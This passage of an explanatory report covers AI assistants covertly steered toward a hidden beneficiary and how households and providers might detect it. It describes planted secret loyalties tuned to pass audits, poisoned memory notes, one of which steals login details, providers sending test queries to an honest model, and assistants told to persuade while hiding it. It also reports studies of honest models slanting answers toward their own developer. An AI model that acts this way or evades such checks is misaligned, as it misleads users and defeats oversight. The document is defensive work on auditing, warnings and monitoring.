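A flagged model should therefore go on to another test. The next table assumes that every test has the same error rates and that the tests are independent, so a clean model that fails one test is no more likely than other clean models to fail the next.

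| Tests failed | Models with a loyalty | Clean models | Share with a loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Two out of two | 64 | 250 | 20% |
| Three out of three | 51 | 12 | 80% |

The second test removes 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears 16 of the 80 models that have a hidden loyalty. A provider that acts only when a model fails all three tests will miss nearly half of the models with a loyalty. It is better to follow each failed test with a more expensive investigation than to rely on the last test alone.

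It is hard to make the two tests independent. A clean model that often recommends an insurer because the insurer's policies are cheaper may fail both a questioning test and a comparison of its recommendations for that same reason. If half the clean models that failed the first test also failed the second, about 2,500 would remain alongside the 64 models with a loyalty, which would make up only 2.5% of the total.

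Two sets of questions will both miss a loyalty that neither activates, so passing both is little more reassuring than passing one. A better second test uses a different kind of evidence. If questioning produces a suspicious answer about an insurer, the auditor could search the training data for that insurer or compare the model with its clean original. If that test also came back positive, the two results together would be much stronger evidence of a hidden loyalty than the answer alone.

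Passing the test in this example lowers the chance of a hidden loyalty from 0.1% to about 0.02%. This assumes an 80% detection rate, which no method has been shown to reach for loyalties in general. An auditor who ran a static test on Lamerton and Roger's models without knowing the beneficiary found nothing, so a pass would have barely lowered the chance.

### Whether loyalties are easier to defend against than accidents

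*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that a specific beneficiary gives defenders a starting point that they lack against unintended misalignment. Unintended misalignment could take almost any form, but a loyalty has to favour someone, so an auditor can list the likely candidates, change the names in otherwise identical tests and see who gains. Lamerton and Roger's comparison of politicians is a small demonstration that this can work.

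Planting a loyalty also requires interfering with training, which can leave evidence in data or logs, as the previous section described. More elaborate loyalties may leave more evidence. Lamerton and Roger found that the loyalty they planted took far more training data to install than a simple backdoor did.

The main objection is that the foothold may not help much. Lamerton and Roger gave their level 4 auditors the beneficiary's name, and most of the tests still found little or nothing. The auditors also needed to know when the loyalty would activate. A real auditor would start without either fact, and the beneficiary might be a subsidiary or a lobbying group that nobody thought to put on the list.

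An attacker can refine a hidden loyalty until it passes the tests they expect, which could include cartridges and probes. Accidental faults can be hard to find too, especially if the model learns to hide them.

Changing the insurers' names would reveal that a model favors one of them, but not whether anybody planted the preference. The training data will contain more about a large insurer than a small one, and the model may recommend the large one more often because the data included more good reviews of it. The couple would want the slant corrected either way, but a planted one would also mean that someone had got into the provider's training process.

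The provider may itself have sold influence over the assistant, in which case it can withhold the training data, the clean original model and the activations, or supply false ones.

On balance, the argument is convincing for a commercial loyalty that affects ordinary customers. The list of possible beneficiaries is short, the conditions are easy to reproduce, and a slant large enough to be profitable should appear in enough answers to be detected. The argument is much weaker for a loyalty triggered only by one rare kind of user. In that case, an auditor who knows about secret loyalties but has no suspected beneficiary is hardly better off than one looking for an accidental flaw.

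## Why users rarely notice steering, and which warnings help

Few households will audit a model, so catching a slanted insurance recommendation may depend on the couple noticing it themselves. To do that, they need something to compare it with, such as a quote they found without the assistant. They also need feedback, such as a later event that shows whether the advice was good. Finally, they need a reason to check, because collecting quotes takes an evening and they got the assistant to save time.

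The forged roofing invoice provides all three, but slanted insurance advice may provide none. After three years with the assistant, the couple no longer collect their own quotes, and the assistant is as polite and useful as ever. If they have a 5% chance of making a claim in any year, there is about a 90% chance (0.95²) that they will go two years without a claim that could expose a weak policy.

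### Choosing without a comparison

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks chose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would pick one of these 20% of the time, and promoted them in different ways.

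| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

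Participants said afterwards whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of those products that really were sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed no bias. When the assistant hid its intent, 14.6% of participants noticed bias, and 68% of the products they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives about 10%, close to the 9.5% in the table. Accuracy was low mainly because few people suspected the assistant, since those who did could usually work out what it was selling.

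The large effect came from the instruction to persuade. Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. Hiding the intent reduced choices in the sponsor's favor by a third, but it also reduced detection accuracy by nearly half. Someone who wants to steer a household for years would probably accept less influence over each choice to be harder to detect.

The models promoting sponsored books seldom invented facts. They wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book than on the others, which they described flatly and with caveats. The flat descriptions and caveats were the best predictors of people's choices. Praise had no measurable link with those choices, probably because the models praised almost every sponsored book. The models picked their own tactics, so the results don't prove which tactics worked. But users who watch for lies or a hard sell could easily miss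 the steering when an assistant calls a rival's insurance policy "fine for some people, though do check the exclusions".

The researchers asked participants not to look the books up on the web, which made comparison harder than it would be at home. The stakes were also low, since the average book cost $7.40 and the study took about 11 minutes. People might take more care when choosing home insurance, but they also tend to know less about it than about what they like to read.

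Participants' satisfaction did not reveal the steering either. They could keep their book or swap it for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who wanted to keep their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. A provider that relied on complaints or satisfaction scores to detect steering would probably have missed it.

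### Advice that nobody checks

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied feedback directly in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions with definite right answers in subjects such as physics, probability and logic. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each.

In the third of four experiments, 203 students talked to an AI adviser that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation and others never did. In the fifth conversation, every adviser argued for a wrong answer. The researchers chose a question that the student had already answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). The table gives the share of students who switched to the wrong answer.

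| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Students who saw the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not detectably reduce the adviser's influence. The gap between 48% and 38% is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that a bad adviser persuades people better than a good one. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the students felt unsure about the last question, and the adviser with the bad record persuaded them 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the one with the good record.

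The 67% is the most worrying figure for a household. These students had seen their adviser proved right four times, and two thirds of them then let it talk them out of a correct answer. Feedback protected students from an adviser that was wrong from the start, but when the adviser was right at first, feedback built trust that it could exploit once it began giving wrong advice. A hijacked assistant is like the second adviser, since it may have given the couple three years of sound advice about the boiler before anyone planted a note about insurers.

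Jones and colleagues conclude that people tend to begin with high trust in an AI and lower it only when they see evidence of mistakes. In the fourth experiment, participants deferred to the AI adviser in 83% of their first disagreements, before it had any track record, compared with 50% for human advisers. After the AI had given four correct answers, the rate was 90%, which was not a significant rise.

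Even users who notice the mistakes may misjudge the cause. In the first experiment, students whose adviser was always wrong could see that it was unreliable, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. The adviser was following instructions to mislead them. A couple who catch a bad recommendation might likewise assume it was a mistake, correct it and carry on.

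Prior knowledge gives some protection. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI would talk people out of a correct answer 82% of the time if they were 50% confident, and 60% if they were 90% confident. Few people are that confident about the flood exclusions in their home insurance. The feedback in these experiments was also unusually good, since it arrived within minutes and left no doubt about who was right. If an insurer refuses a claim, the couple may blame the insurer, the small print or themselves before they suspect the assistant.

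### How trust grows with use

A long relationship gives the couple more chances to catch the assistant in a contradiction, but it could also make them less inclined to check. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested how people's attitudes change over five days. The 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking an AI for advice about their relationships with other people. One group used a model that knew nothing about them. A second used one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, much as the household's assistant draws on its memory. A third used one with a profile of them based on a long questionnaire.

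| Outcome | Change over the five days | Effect of remembering earlier conversations | Effect of having a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the AI | Rose | None found | None found |
| Seeing it as competent and useful | Rose | None found | None found |
| Willingness to follow its advice | Rose | Started lower | Started lower, then rose faster |
| Personal details shared in the chat | Rose | Rose faster | No clear effect |
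| Comfort with asking friends and experts for advice | Fell | Fell as well | Prevented most of the fall |

Most of the growth in trust therefore came from repeated use, and personalisation added little. The changes in the first three rows were small, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations a day, but they were in the same direction in every group. Every group used an AI, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of using one from the effect of filling in the same questionnaire for five days.

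The last row matters because users can also compare the assistant's advice with what friends and experts say. If the couple grow less comfortable asking a neighbour which insurer paid claims after the last flood, they lose a check that the assistant can't influence.

In a final task, people whose model had remembered them accepted more of its plausible suggestions than people whose model had not, but no more of its impossible ones. This result is tentative, but it matters for steering because advice such as renewing with a slightly more expensive insurer is plausible.

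Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, followed people for longer, collecting four weekly conversations from each of 770 Italian adults (3,080 in all). Each person talked to the same model throughout about the same topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation). After every session, participants rated how far their opinion had moved and how firmly they still held their original view. They also said how they would split €100 between themselves and a charity. Researchers can use the data to see whether a person's views keep moving in the same direction or settle after the first week.

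The study encouraged more scepticism than ordinary use would, because the chat page showed cards that encouraged people to demand details, argue back and question the assistant's certainty. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four weeks, and those who disliked talking to an AI may have been the first to leave.

Participants in these two studies had long contact with their assistants, unlike those in the bookshop experiment, but the assistants had no hidden beneficiary. The experiments with a hidden agenda, including those on warnings below, mostly lasted under an hour and used an assistant that was new to the participants. The adviser that turned after four correct answers comes closest to a hijack, but it had built its good record in minutes. None of these experiments measures how often people notice when someone hijacks an assistant they have relied on for years.

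To test this directly, researchers would give people an honest assistant for several months, then turn it against a random half of them and record how long they took to notice. The test would be expensive, and researchers would have to protect participants from real losses. Until someone runs it, a defender should not assume that the couple's long experience will help them notice steering. The results on trust suggest, if anything, that long experience makes steering harder to notice.

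### Four kinds of warning

The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment are the most familiar kind of warning. Three other teams tried different ones:

- Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, put an animated dog beside the chat. The dog barks when a separate model detects manipulation, then names the type and asks the user to think again.
- Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tagged each manipulative reply. Users could open it to see the relevant words, the tactic and the hidden aim.
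- Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed people a short notice before the conversation. It explained that someone can prompt an AI to persuade and that it may present information selectively.

| Warning | People compared | Measure | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and a notice in the bookshop | 804 | Chose a sponsored book | 61.2% | 55.5% (not a significant change) |
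| Barking dog that the user can dismiss | 60 | Followed manipulative suggestions | 71.7% | 53.7% |
| Tags and explanations | 488 | Movement towards the hidden aim, on a 100-point scale | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Short notice about AI persuasion | 3,208 | Change in political attitudes | Varied by topic | 48% less |

The labels raised people's accuracy in spotting promoted books from 17.9% to 35.1%, but hardly changed what they chose. The bookshop experiment was designed to detect differences of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed a small benefit. The dog, by contrast, changed people's choices without any measurable rise in awareness.

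### Better choices without more awareness

In the test of the dog, 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with an AI that followed a partial script. Ten of its 28 replies contained some form of manipulation. In one, the AI described a hotel warmly and its competitor in one plain sentence, although the favoured hotel cost more and had lower ratings. Half of the people who saw no warning chose the favoured hotel, compared with 13% of those who had the dismissable dog.

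Testers could also click a flag on any message they found manipulative. The people with the dog flagged 4.3% of the manipulative messages and those without it flagged 3.7%, which was not a significant difference. Afterwards, the two groups gave similar ratings of how much manipulation they had seen. Across the whole experiment, 80% of people flagged no manipulative messages.

A well-timed warning may lead someone to reconsider one hotel without changing their opinion of the assistant. People may also have seen no point in flagging a message that the warning had already marked, but that doesn't explain the similar ratings afterwards. A provider that judges a warning by asking users whether they noticed manipulation could discard one that works, or keep a label that people notice and ignore.

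The other versions of the dog did not significantly reduce the share of manipulative suggestions that people followed. That share was about 60% with a briefing before the tasks, and 63.0% when the dog required a written answer before the conversation could continue. Each group had only 30 people, so these results don't establish that the dismissable version is better than the others. But they give designers little reason to require a written answer, which is more annoying for users.

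For each person in the dismissable group, the dog gave about 13 warnings in 28 replies. It caught about nine of the ten scripted manipulations, and the other four or so warnings were on replies that the script meant to be neutral. People might tolerate this for half an hour, but in a household they would soon stop heeding the warnings, as with the 20 daily approval requests. The published compliance rate also counts only manipulative suggestions, so it doesn't distinguish people who resisted manipulation from people who had become reluctant to accept any suggestion.

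Flattery seems particularly hard to catch. Testers went along with the AI after 77% of its flattering messages and flagged 4% of them. Jones and colleagues similarly found that the adviser's odds of winning someone over were about two and a half times as high when its opening message flattered them, though the researchers did not assign flattery at random.

### Warnings that need a detector

The tags that Smith and colleagues tested had the largest effect of the four, but they came directly from a plan that the manipulative AI wrote before each reply, in which it chose a tactic and a hidden aim. A real defender would not have that plan, because an attacker who hijacks an assistant will not supply it.

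Smith and colleagues also tried to create tags from the conversation alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies by hand and agreed only moderately with each other. A language model's labels hardly agreed with theirs. The 78% reduction in belief change is therefore best read as an estimate of what accurate warnings might achieve if someone could build a reliable detector.

A detector that recognises manipulative language might still miss the conversations that matter. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked an AI everyday questions, such as whether to start investing or whether companies can be trusted with their data. In some conversations, the AI had a hidden incentive, which could be harmful or well meant. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after, and their ratings changed by about 16 points on average, in one direction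 or the other.

Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations with measures from earlier research on manipulation. Only one of the nine scores correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs had moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). That score was a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, not a search for particular tactics. Language models did better when asked to predict each person's new belief rating directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. But their predictions were typically off by about 15 points, which is too much for a useful warning about one conversation. The study measured beliefs right after the chat, so it can't show how long the changes lasted.

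The bookshop results suggest one reason why steering is hard to detect. If the most effective tactic is to say little about the alternatives, the reply may contain no manipulative sentence for a detector to find.

People who did get accurate warnings often carried on as before. In the conversations with tags, 40.5% of users' messages showed no resistance, although this count includes the first few messages, before any warning appeared. Fewer than 5% challenged the AI's motives. People who more often went along with the AI tended to move further towards its hidden aim, while those who argued with its claims tended to move less. Accusing it of manipulation was not reliably linked to which way beliefs moved. These are correlations, but they suggest that the couple would do better to ask the assistant why the cheaper policy is unsuitable than whether it is biased.

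### A notice that needs no detector

The short notice that Orchinik and Rand tested avoids the detection problem because everyone sees the same text. Their participants discussed housing policy or one of 15 other political issues with an AI instructed to change their minds. The notice cut the change in attitudes by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. That reduction was about two points on a 100-point scale, because the conversations often moved people only a little.

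In one of the two experiments, some people also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this worked no better than the general notice. This is encouraging for a household, since nobody could tell the couple in advance which insurer a planted note would favour.

It is less clear that the notice would work for insurance. In the bookshop, people also received a warning in advance, and most still bought what the assistant was promoting. One possible reason is that the political AI usually argued against a view the person already held, so a warned user had something to defend, while most people arrive at a bookshop or an insurance renewal without a firm preference. The experiments by Jones and colleagues fit this explanation, because people with little confidence in their own answer were the easiest to sway. Participants in those experiments also followed bad advice even though the instructions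 told them that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically.

A notice that helps when shown once before a single conversation may also become less effective when users see it repeatedly. None of these studies showed participants the same warning every day for a year, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier research in which people got used to repeated security warnings and stopped responding to them.

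Any warning should come from outside the assistant, because a hijacked assistant could leave out a notice it is supposed to display, or explain it away. The watchdog therefore runs on a separate model, but that model has to read the user's conversations. The watchdog's designers chose a model with public weights so that later versions might run on the user's own device. Even then, the watchdog could not warn anyone about a purchase the assistant made overnight without a conversation.

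### The price of general distrust

Warnings would do harm if they made people reject good advice along with bad. The evidence is mixed. Orchinik and Rand measured trust in AI before and after the conversation, and their notice lowered it by less than one point out of 100, which was not significant. In Smith and colleagues' study, general trust fell among all participants, with or without tags, after everyone had learned that the AI was manipulative. The belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among those who had seen the tags.

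Trust in AI only roughly indicates whether people still take good advice. A better test would mix honest and slanted recommendations and count how many of each kind people accept.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an honest assistant saves the couple 8% of the $12,000 a year it advises on, or $960. After reading an alarming article, they ignore half of the assistant's recommendations, which costs them $480 a year. If there is a 5% chance that a planted note is costing them $600 a year, ignoring half the advice saves them an average of only $15 a year (0.05 × 0.5 × $600). Blanket distrust therefore costs more than it saves unless compromise is very common or very expensive.

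Checking a few decisions carefully takes much less effort. Whenever a policy comes up for renewal, the couple could get one quote directly from another insurer, without using the assistant. An hour a year would be well spent if it revealed a slant that was costing them $600, and they could still trust the assistant's advice about printers without checking it.

They could also ask for a table that gives each option equal space and lists the same facts about it, such as the price, excess, flood cover and main exclusions. This makes it harder for the assistant to dismiss a rival in half a sentence. A compromised assistant could still leave a rival out or misstate its terms, so the couple should check at least one row against the insurer's own documents. None of these experiments tested such a table, but it targets the tactic that best predicted people's choices in the bookshop.

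To get some feedback, the couple could write down the runner-up for each large purchase and look up its price and reviews a year later. These checks should go on a calendar that the assistant doesn't manage. In the bookshop, fewer than one person in six grew suspicious of an assistant that was hiding its intent, so a plan that the couple start only when they feel suspicious will usually go unused.

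## Monitoring a running assistant for slow drift

Software can do some of this checking before anyone gets suspicious. It logs each recommendation, counts how often each company comes up, and raises an alarm when one company's share has grown by more than chance would explain.

The software has more recommendations to count for everyday shopping than for insurance. Suppose that about twice a week the assistant tells the couple where to buy something, and 20% of these recommendations are for one chain of shops. A planted note then raises the chain's share to 30%. The couple would hear about that chain one extra time every five weeks, which they would be unlikely to notice.

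### Choosing a baseline

The 20% is the baseline with which the software compares later recommendations. The couple could take this baseline from the assistant's past recommendations, from a clean copy of the assistant without its memory, or from another provider's model.

The assistant's past recommendations already reflect the couple's tastes and the shops near them, but it makes only about 104 a year. If 20% of a year's recommendations went to the chain, the chain's true long-run share could be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. The recommendations also have to come from before the compromise.

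Ordinary updates can move this baseline too. In tests of AI shopping agents, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that replacing a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release substantially changed which products the agent bought. The preview tended to pick from the bottom row of the page, and the official release from the top.

Xie (2026) notes in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that a fixed baseline may not suit a system that keeps learning. But if the baseline is updated every year, an attacker could raise the chain's share by two points a year without any single year's rise standing out, and after five years the share would be 30%. It is safer to keep the first year's record permanently and compare each new year with both that record and the year before.

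A clean copy runs the same model on the same day, so updates and price changes affect both versions equally. Like the new account described earlier, it can't reveal a slant in the model itself. The two versions will also differ for legitimate reasons, such as what the assistant has learned about the user's preferences. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a test of personalisation, passes an assistant only if its answer with memory reflects the user's preferences in a way that its answer without memory does not.

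A worse answer with memory does not show that someone has tampered with the memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people preferred the answer written with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without it in 41.9%. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems made models agree with users' misconceptions at rates up to 40% higher than in-context baselines.

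Another provider's model can serve as an outside comparison, but it isn't neutral. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and found that they tend to share the same favourites. When a user asked for a recommendation and then asked which one the model would pick, the brand named most often typically made up more than 60% of the answers. If a planted note favours a brand that most models already pick, the comparison will show little.

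Providers' models also differ in ways that nobody planted. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, put more than 2,000 realistic questions to GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. GPT and Gemini markedly favoured American companies and places, while DeepSeek was more balanced. When Parikh asked models to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of answers, and other companies' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other models did.

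Whichever baseline the couple choose, they should keep the wording of the questions the same. Models usually answer Nike when asked to name a running shoe brand but Brooks when asked to recommend one. Parikh also found that a routine stage of training, in which a model learns which of two answers is better, moved brand choices by 11 to 24 percentage points in three openly documented models, even though the training data contained almost no brands. A legitimate update could therefore shift brand choices more than the planted note.

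### Honest models have favourites too

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested whether uncompromised models slant their answers. They asked questions whose answers are hard to check, changed one detail that should not matter, and compared the results over many attempts.

In one test, the user asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years and mentioned a possible investment. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the investment was in Anthropic, their developer, than when it was in another AI company. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias against Google.

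Another user was weighing a better-paid but duller job and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. When the offer came from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper about making one's job more interesting in 50% of answers, compared with only 15% when taking the offer meant leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of that paper were also more favourable to the move when the offer came from Anthropic. Most of the models tested mentioned a possible bias less than 1% of the time, although Fable 5 did so in more than half of its answers about an Anthropic offer.

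These biases towards a model's own company were small, but a moral preference had a much larger effect. When the user promised to donate to a good cause if an estimate fell on one side of a threshold, the most biased models gave estimates on that side about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results don't show which company's models are the most biased.

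A monitor that flags any slant would therefore raise an alarm about almost any model. It is fairer to compare a model with its own normal behaviour, including its usual favourites. Detecting a bias also takes many answers, because citing the paper was reasonable in any single reply and only the gap between 50% and 15% revealed the bias.

Counting recommendations would not have revealed that bias, because the model never recommended either job. The couple's log should therefore record the alternatives and reasons the assistant gave, as well as the shop it chose.

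If another AI scores those reasons, it may have biases of its own. Betley and colleagues gave two coding assistants a file of answers labelled with the names of different models, although one model had written them all. Both assistants preferred answers attributed to more capable models, and in some tests they preferred their own company's label. The bias disappeared when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers. A household's software should likewise replace company names with letters before an AI judges the log.

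### How long one household would have to wait

Suppose the couple know that the chain's honest share is 20% and want to detect a rise to 30%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real rise. Let p₀ be the old share and p₁ the new one. The number of recommendations they need is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

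The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit in a test that looks only for a rise, and the 0.842 comes from the 80% chance of detection. With the couple's figures,

n = [(0.658 + 0.386) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 109.

At two recommendations a week, collecting 109 takes about a year. The chain would get about 22 of them by chance and about 33 after the rise, and the test would raise an alarm at around 29.

Halving the rise makes detection take four times as long. For an increase from 20% to 25%, the formula gives [(0.658 + 0.364) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 418 recommendations, or four years. For home insurance, with one recommendation a year, detecting even the larger rise would take more than a century.

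These figures are optimistic because they treat the old 20% share as certain. If the couple have to estimate it from the assistant's past recommendations, they need about 231 from before the change and another 231 from after it, which is more than four years of records in all.

### A running test

Another drawback of the fixed test is that the couple don't know when to start it. If they checked after every recommendation and stopped at the first significant result, their false alarm rate would be far above 5%. CUSUM (cumulative sum) is a test designed for continuous checking. In *Sequential change-point detection*, Wang and Xie (2022) trace it to a 1954 paper on quality control.

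Each recommendation is a small piece of evidence. One for the favoured chain is 0.3 ÷ 0.2 = 1.5 times as likely after the change as before it. One for any other shop is 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.875 times as likely. Taking natural logarithms lets the software add the evidence up instead of multiplying it:

- For the favoured chain, add ln 1.5 = 0.405.
- For any other shop, subtract 0.134, since ln 0.875 = −0.134.
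- If the score falls below zero, reset it to zero.
- Raise the alarm when the score passes 4.6.

In symbols, with z as the amount for the latest recommendation,

new score = max(0, old score + z).

The alarm level of 4.6 is roughly ln 100, so the alarm goes off when the recent run of recommendations is about 100 times as likely under a 30% share as under a 20% share. Twelve recommendations in a row for the chain would trigger it.

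Resetting the score to zero whenever it falls below zero stops past good behaviour from hiding a new problem. Without the reset, three years of honest behaviour would bring the score down to about −8, and if the assistant then became slanted, the score would have to rise by about 8 just to return to zero.

While the assistant is honest, the score changes by an average of 0.2 × 0.4055 − 0.8 × 0.1335 = −0.0257 per recommendation, before any resets. After the change it rises by an average of 0.3 × 0.4055 − 0.7 × 0.1335 = 0.0282. For an alarm level h, standard approximations give

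average wait for detection ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) ÷ 0.0282 = 3.61 ÷ 0.0282 ≈ 130 recommendations,

average gap between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ 0.0257 = 93.9 ÷ 0.0257 ≈ 3,650 recommendations.

For the couple, that means detecting the slant in about 15 months, with one false alarm every 35 years. Repeating the fixed test on each new batch of 109 would give a false alarm about every 21 years.

Both approximations ignore overshoot, the amount by which the last step carries the score past 4.6, so the real waits are somewhat longer. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018) found that this kind of approximation can significantly underestimate the time between false alarms in a similar test, which would mean fewer false alarms for the couple than calculated.

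CUSUM is the fastest possible test for a given rate of false alarms, as Wang and Xie explain, but only if the shares before and after the change exactly match its assumptions. If the chain's honest share were really 22%, false alarms would come about every 1,200 recommendations instead of every 3,650. If the attacker raised the share only to 25%, the score would climb so slowly that detection would take about 360 recommendations, or three and a half years.

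### When one recommendation leads to another

These calculations all assume that recommendations are independent, meaning that one recommendation for the chain doesn't make the next more likely. A long-lived assistant breaks this assumption because it is designed to use what it remembers. If the couple buy a kettle from the chain and are happy with it, the assistant remembers this and recommends the chain for a toaster the next week. Xie argues that analysts should treat a deployed model's answers as a connected history, because earlier answers and the user's reactions shape later ones.

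Suppose the correlation between one recommendation and the next is 0.3 and fades steadily after that. Each recommendation then carries about 54% as much information as an independent one, since (1 − 0.3) ÷ (1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.54, so the fixed test needs about 200 recommendations instead of 109. Correlation affects CUSUM more, because a chance run of recommendations for the chain tends to continue. False alarms would come roughly every 600 recommendations, or about every six years instead of every 35.

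The software can reduce the problem by counting only the first recommendation for each kind of product, though this leaves fewer to count. It could also measure how strongly past recommendations were linked and raise the alarm threshold accordingly.

### Asking the same question with and without memory

The couple can test their assistant without waiting for real purchases. Software can put the same shopping question to it and to a clean copy without its memory, then count how often only one of them picks the chain.

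The number of pairs needed depends on how consistent the answers are. Suppose the couple's assistant picks the chain and the clean copy doesn't in 12% of pairs, the reverse happens in 2%, and in the rest either both pick it or neither does. Detecting that difference by the same standards as before takes about 85 pairs. If the two answers in a pair vary independently, it takes about 230. Either way, the software could finish in an evening, and nobody would need to know the chain's share in earlier years.

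The test questions should be run on a frozen copy of the couple's memory. Otherwise, the assistant may save its answers and add dozens of imaginary shopping trips to the couple's history.

A difference shows that something in the memory biases the assistant towards the chain, but not which note is responsible. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to individual memories. The method pauses the assistant just before it acts, neutralises one retrieved memory, and runs both the original and altered versions to the end. Because a model may also act differently by chance, the method repeats each comparison and takes a majority vote.

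In one example, an assistant that books flights retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but has no effect. Another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, and neutralising that memory is the only change that stops the theft of the user's login details.

Rerunning the assistant with each memory removed in turn is too slow for live use. An assistant that retrieves 15 memories would need 15 extra runs for every action, not counting repeats. Pan and colleagues therefore do the reruns in advance and use the results to train a smaller model that estimates each memory's influence before the assistant acts. The method is designed for actions such as bookings, so it would need to be adapted to detect slanted advice. Testing memories one at a time may also miss a planted note that has been copied elsewhere in the store, because removing one copy changes little while the others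 remain.

### Planting test questions

Software can also mix invented questions into the assistant's ordinary work. For example, it might present a choice between two home insurance policies that differ slightly in price and cover, then repeat the question with the insurers' names swapped, as in the audits described earlier.

At ten questions a week, the software would have 109 answers in 11 weeks. Detection is faster with questions that have a clear best answer. If an honest assistant picks the favoured company's inferior policy only 5% of the time, about 44 such questions are enough to detect a rise to 15%. But a careful attacker would slant only the close decisions, where a biased choice is easy to defend, so the test should include plenty of close decisions.

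Test questions have to look like real ones. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and send them to an honest model, so they use prompts that resemble normal traffic and ask each one only once. To write such questions in bulk, Rienecker and colleagues start from nine kinds of user, such as people on a tight budget or people who value convenience, and have a model write what each might ask before buying something.

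### Pooling across households

A provider, or an outside group with volunteers, can pool recommendations from many homes. A thousand households like this one produce 2,000 recommendations a week. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% takes about 10,000 recommendations, which would take the thousand households five weeks to produce and a single household 96 years.

Pooling fails when the attacker targets a single home. If one home's share in the thousand rises from 20% to 30%, the group's share rises by 0.01 percentage points. The provider could instead run a separate CUSUM for each home, but with a million homes it would get about 28,500 false alarms a year. It could still use the alarms to decide which accounts to test with paired questions.

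Each way of shortening the wait has different blind spots.

| Method | Slant that needs a trigger | One targeted household | Real change in the couple's tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired questions | Missed unless a question contains the trigger | Found if the slant is in the memory | Looks the same as a planted preference |
| Planted questions | Missed unless a question contains the trigger | Found if the questions go through the couple's own assistant | Little effect if the right answer doesn't depend on taste |
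| Pooling | Diluted unless the analyst groups similar situations | Missed | Mostly averages out, unless many people change at once |

Like tests before release, made-up test questions may never include the trigger that makes the assistant favor the third party, even if it is as ordinary as an insurance policy coming up for renewal. But a monitor that also logs the assistant's real decisions will at least record any that favor the third party.

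Changes in taste are harder to handle automatically. If the couple have a baby and the chain sells cheap nappies, the chain's share should rise, and the rise will appear in both the log and the paired questions. The software can only show the couple the notes behind the rise so that they can check whether the notes are true.

### The privacy cost of pooling

A shopping log can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or money trouble. The provider of a cloud-based assistant usually has this information already. But if the provider is the suspect, the couple would have to give the log to somebody else, who could leak it or sell it.

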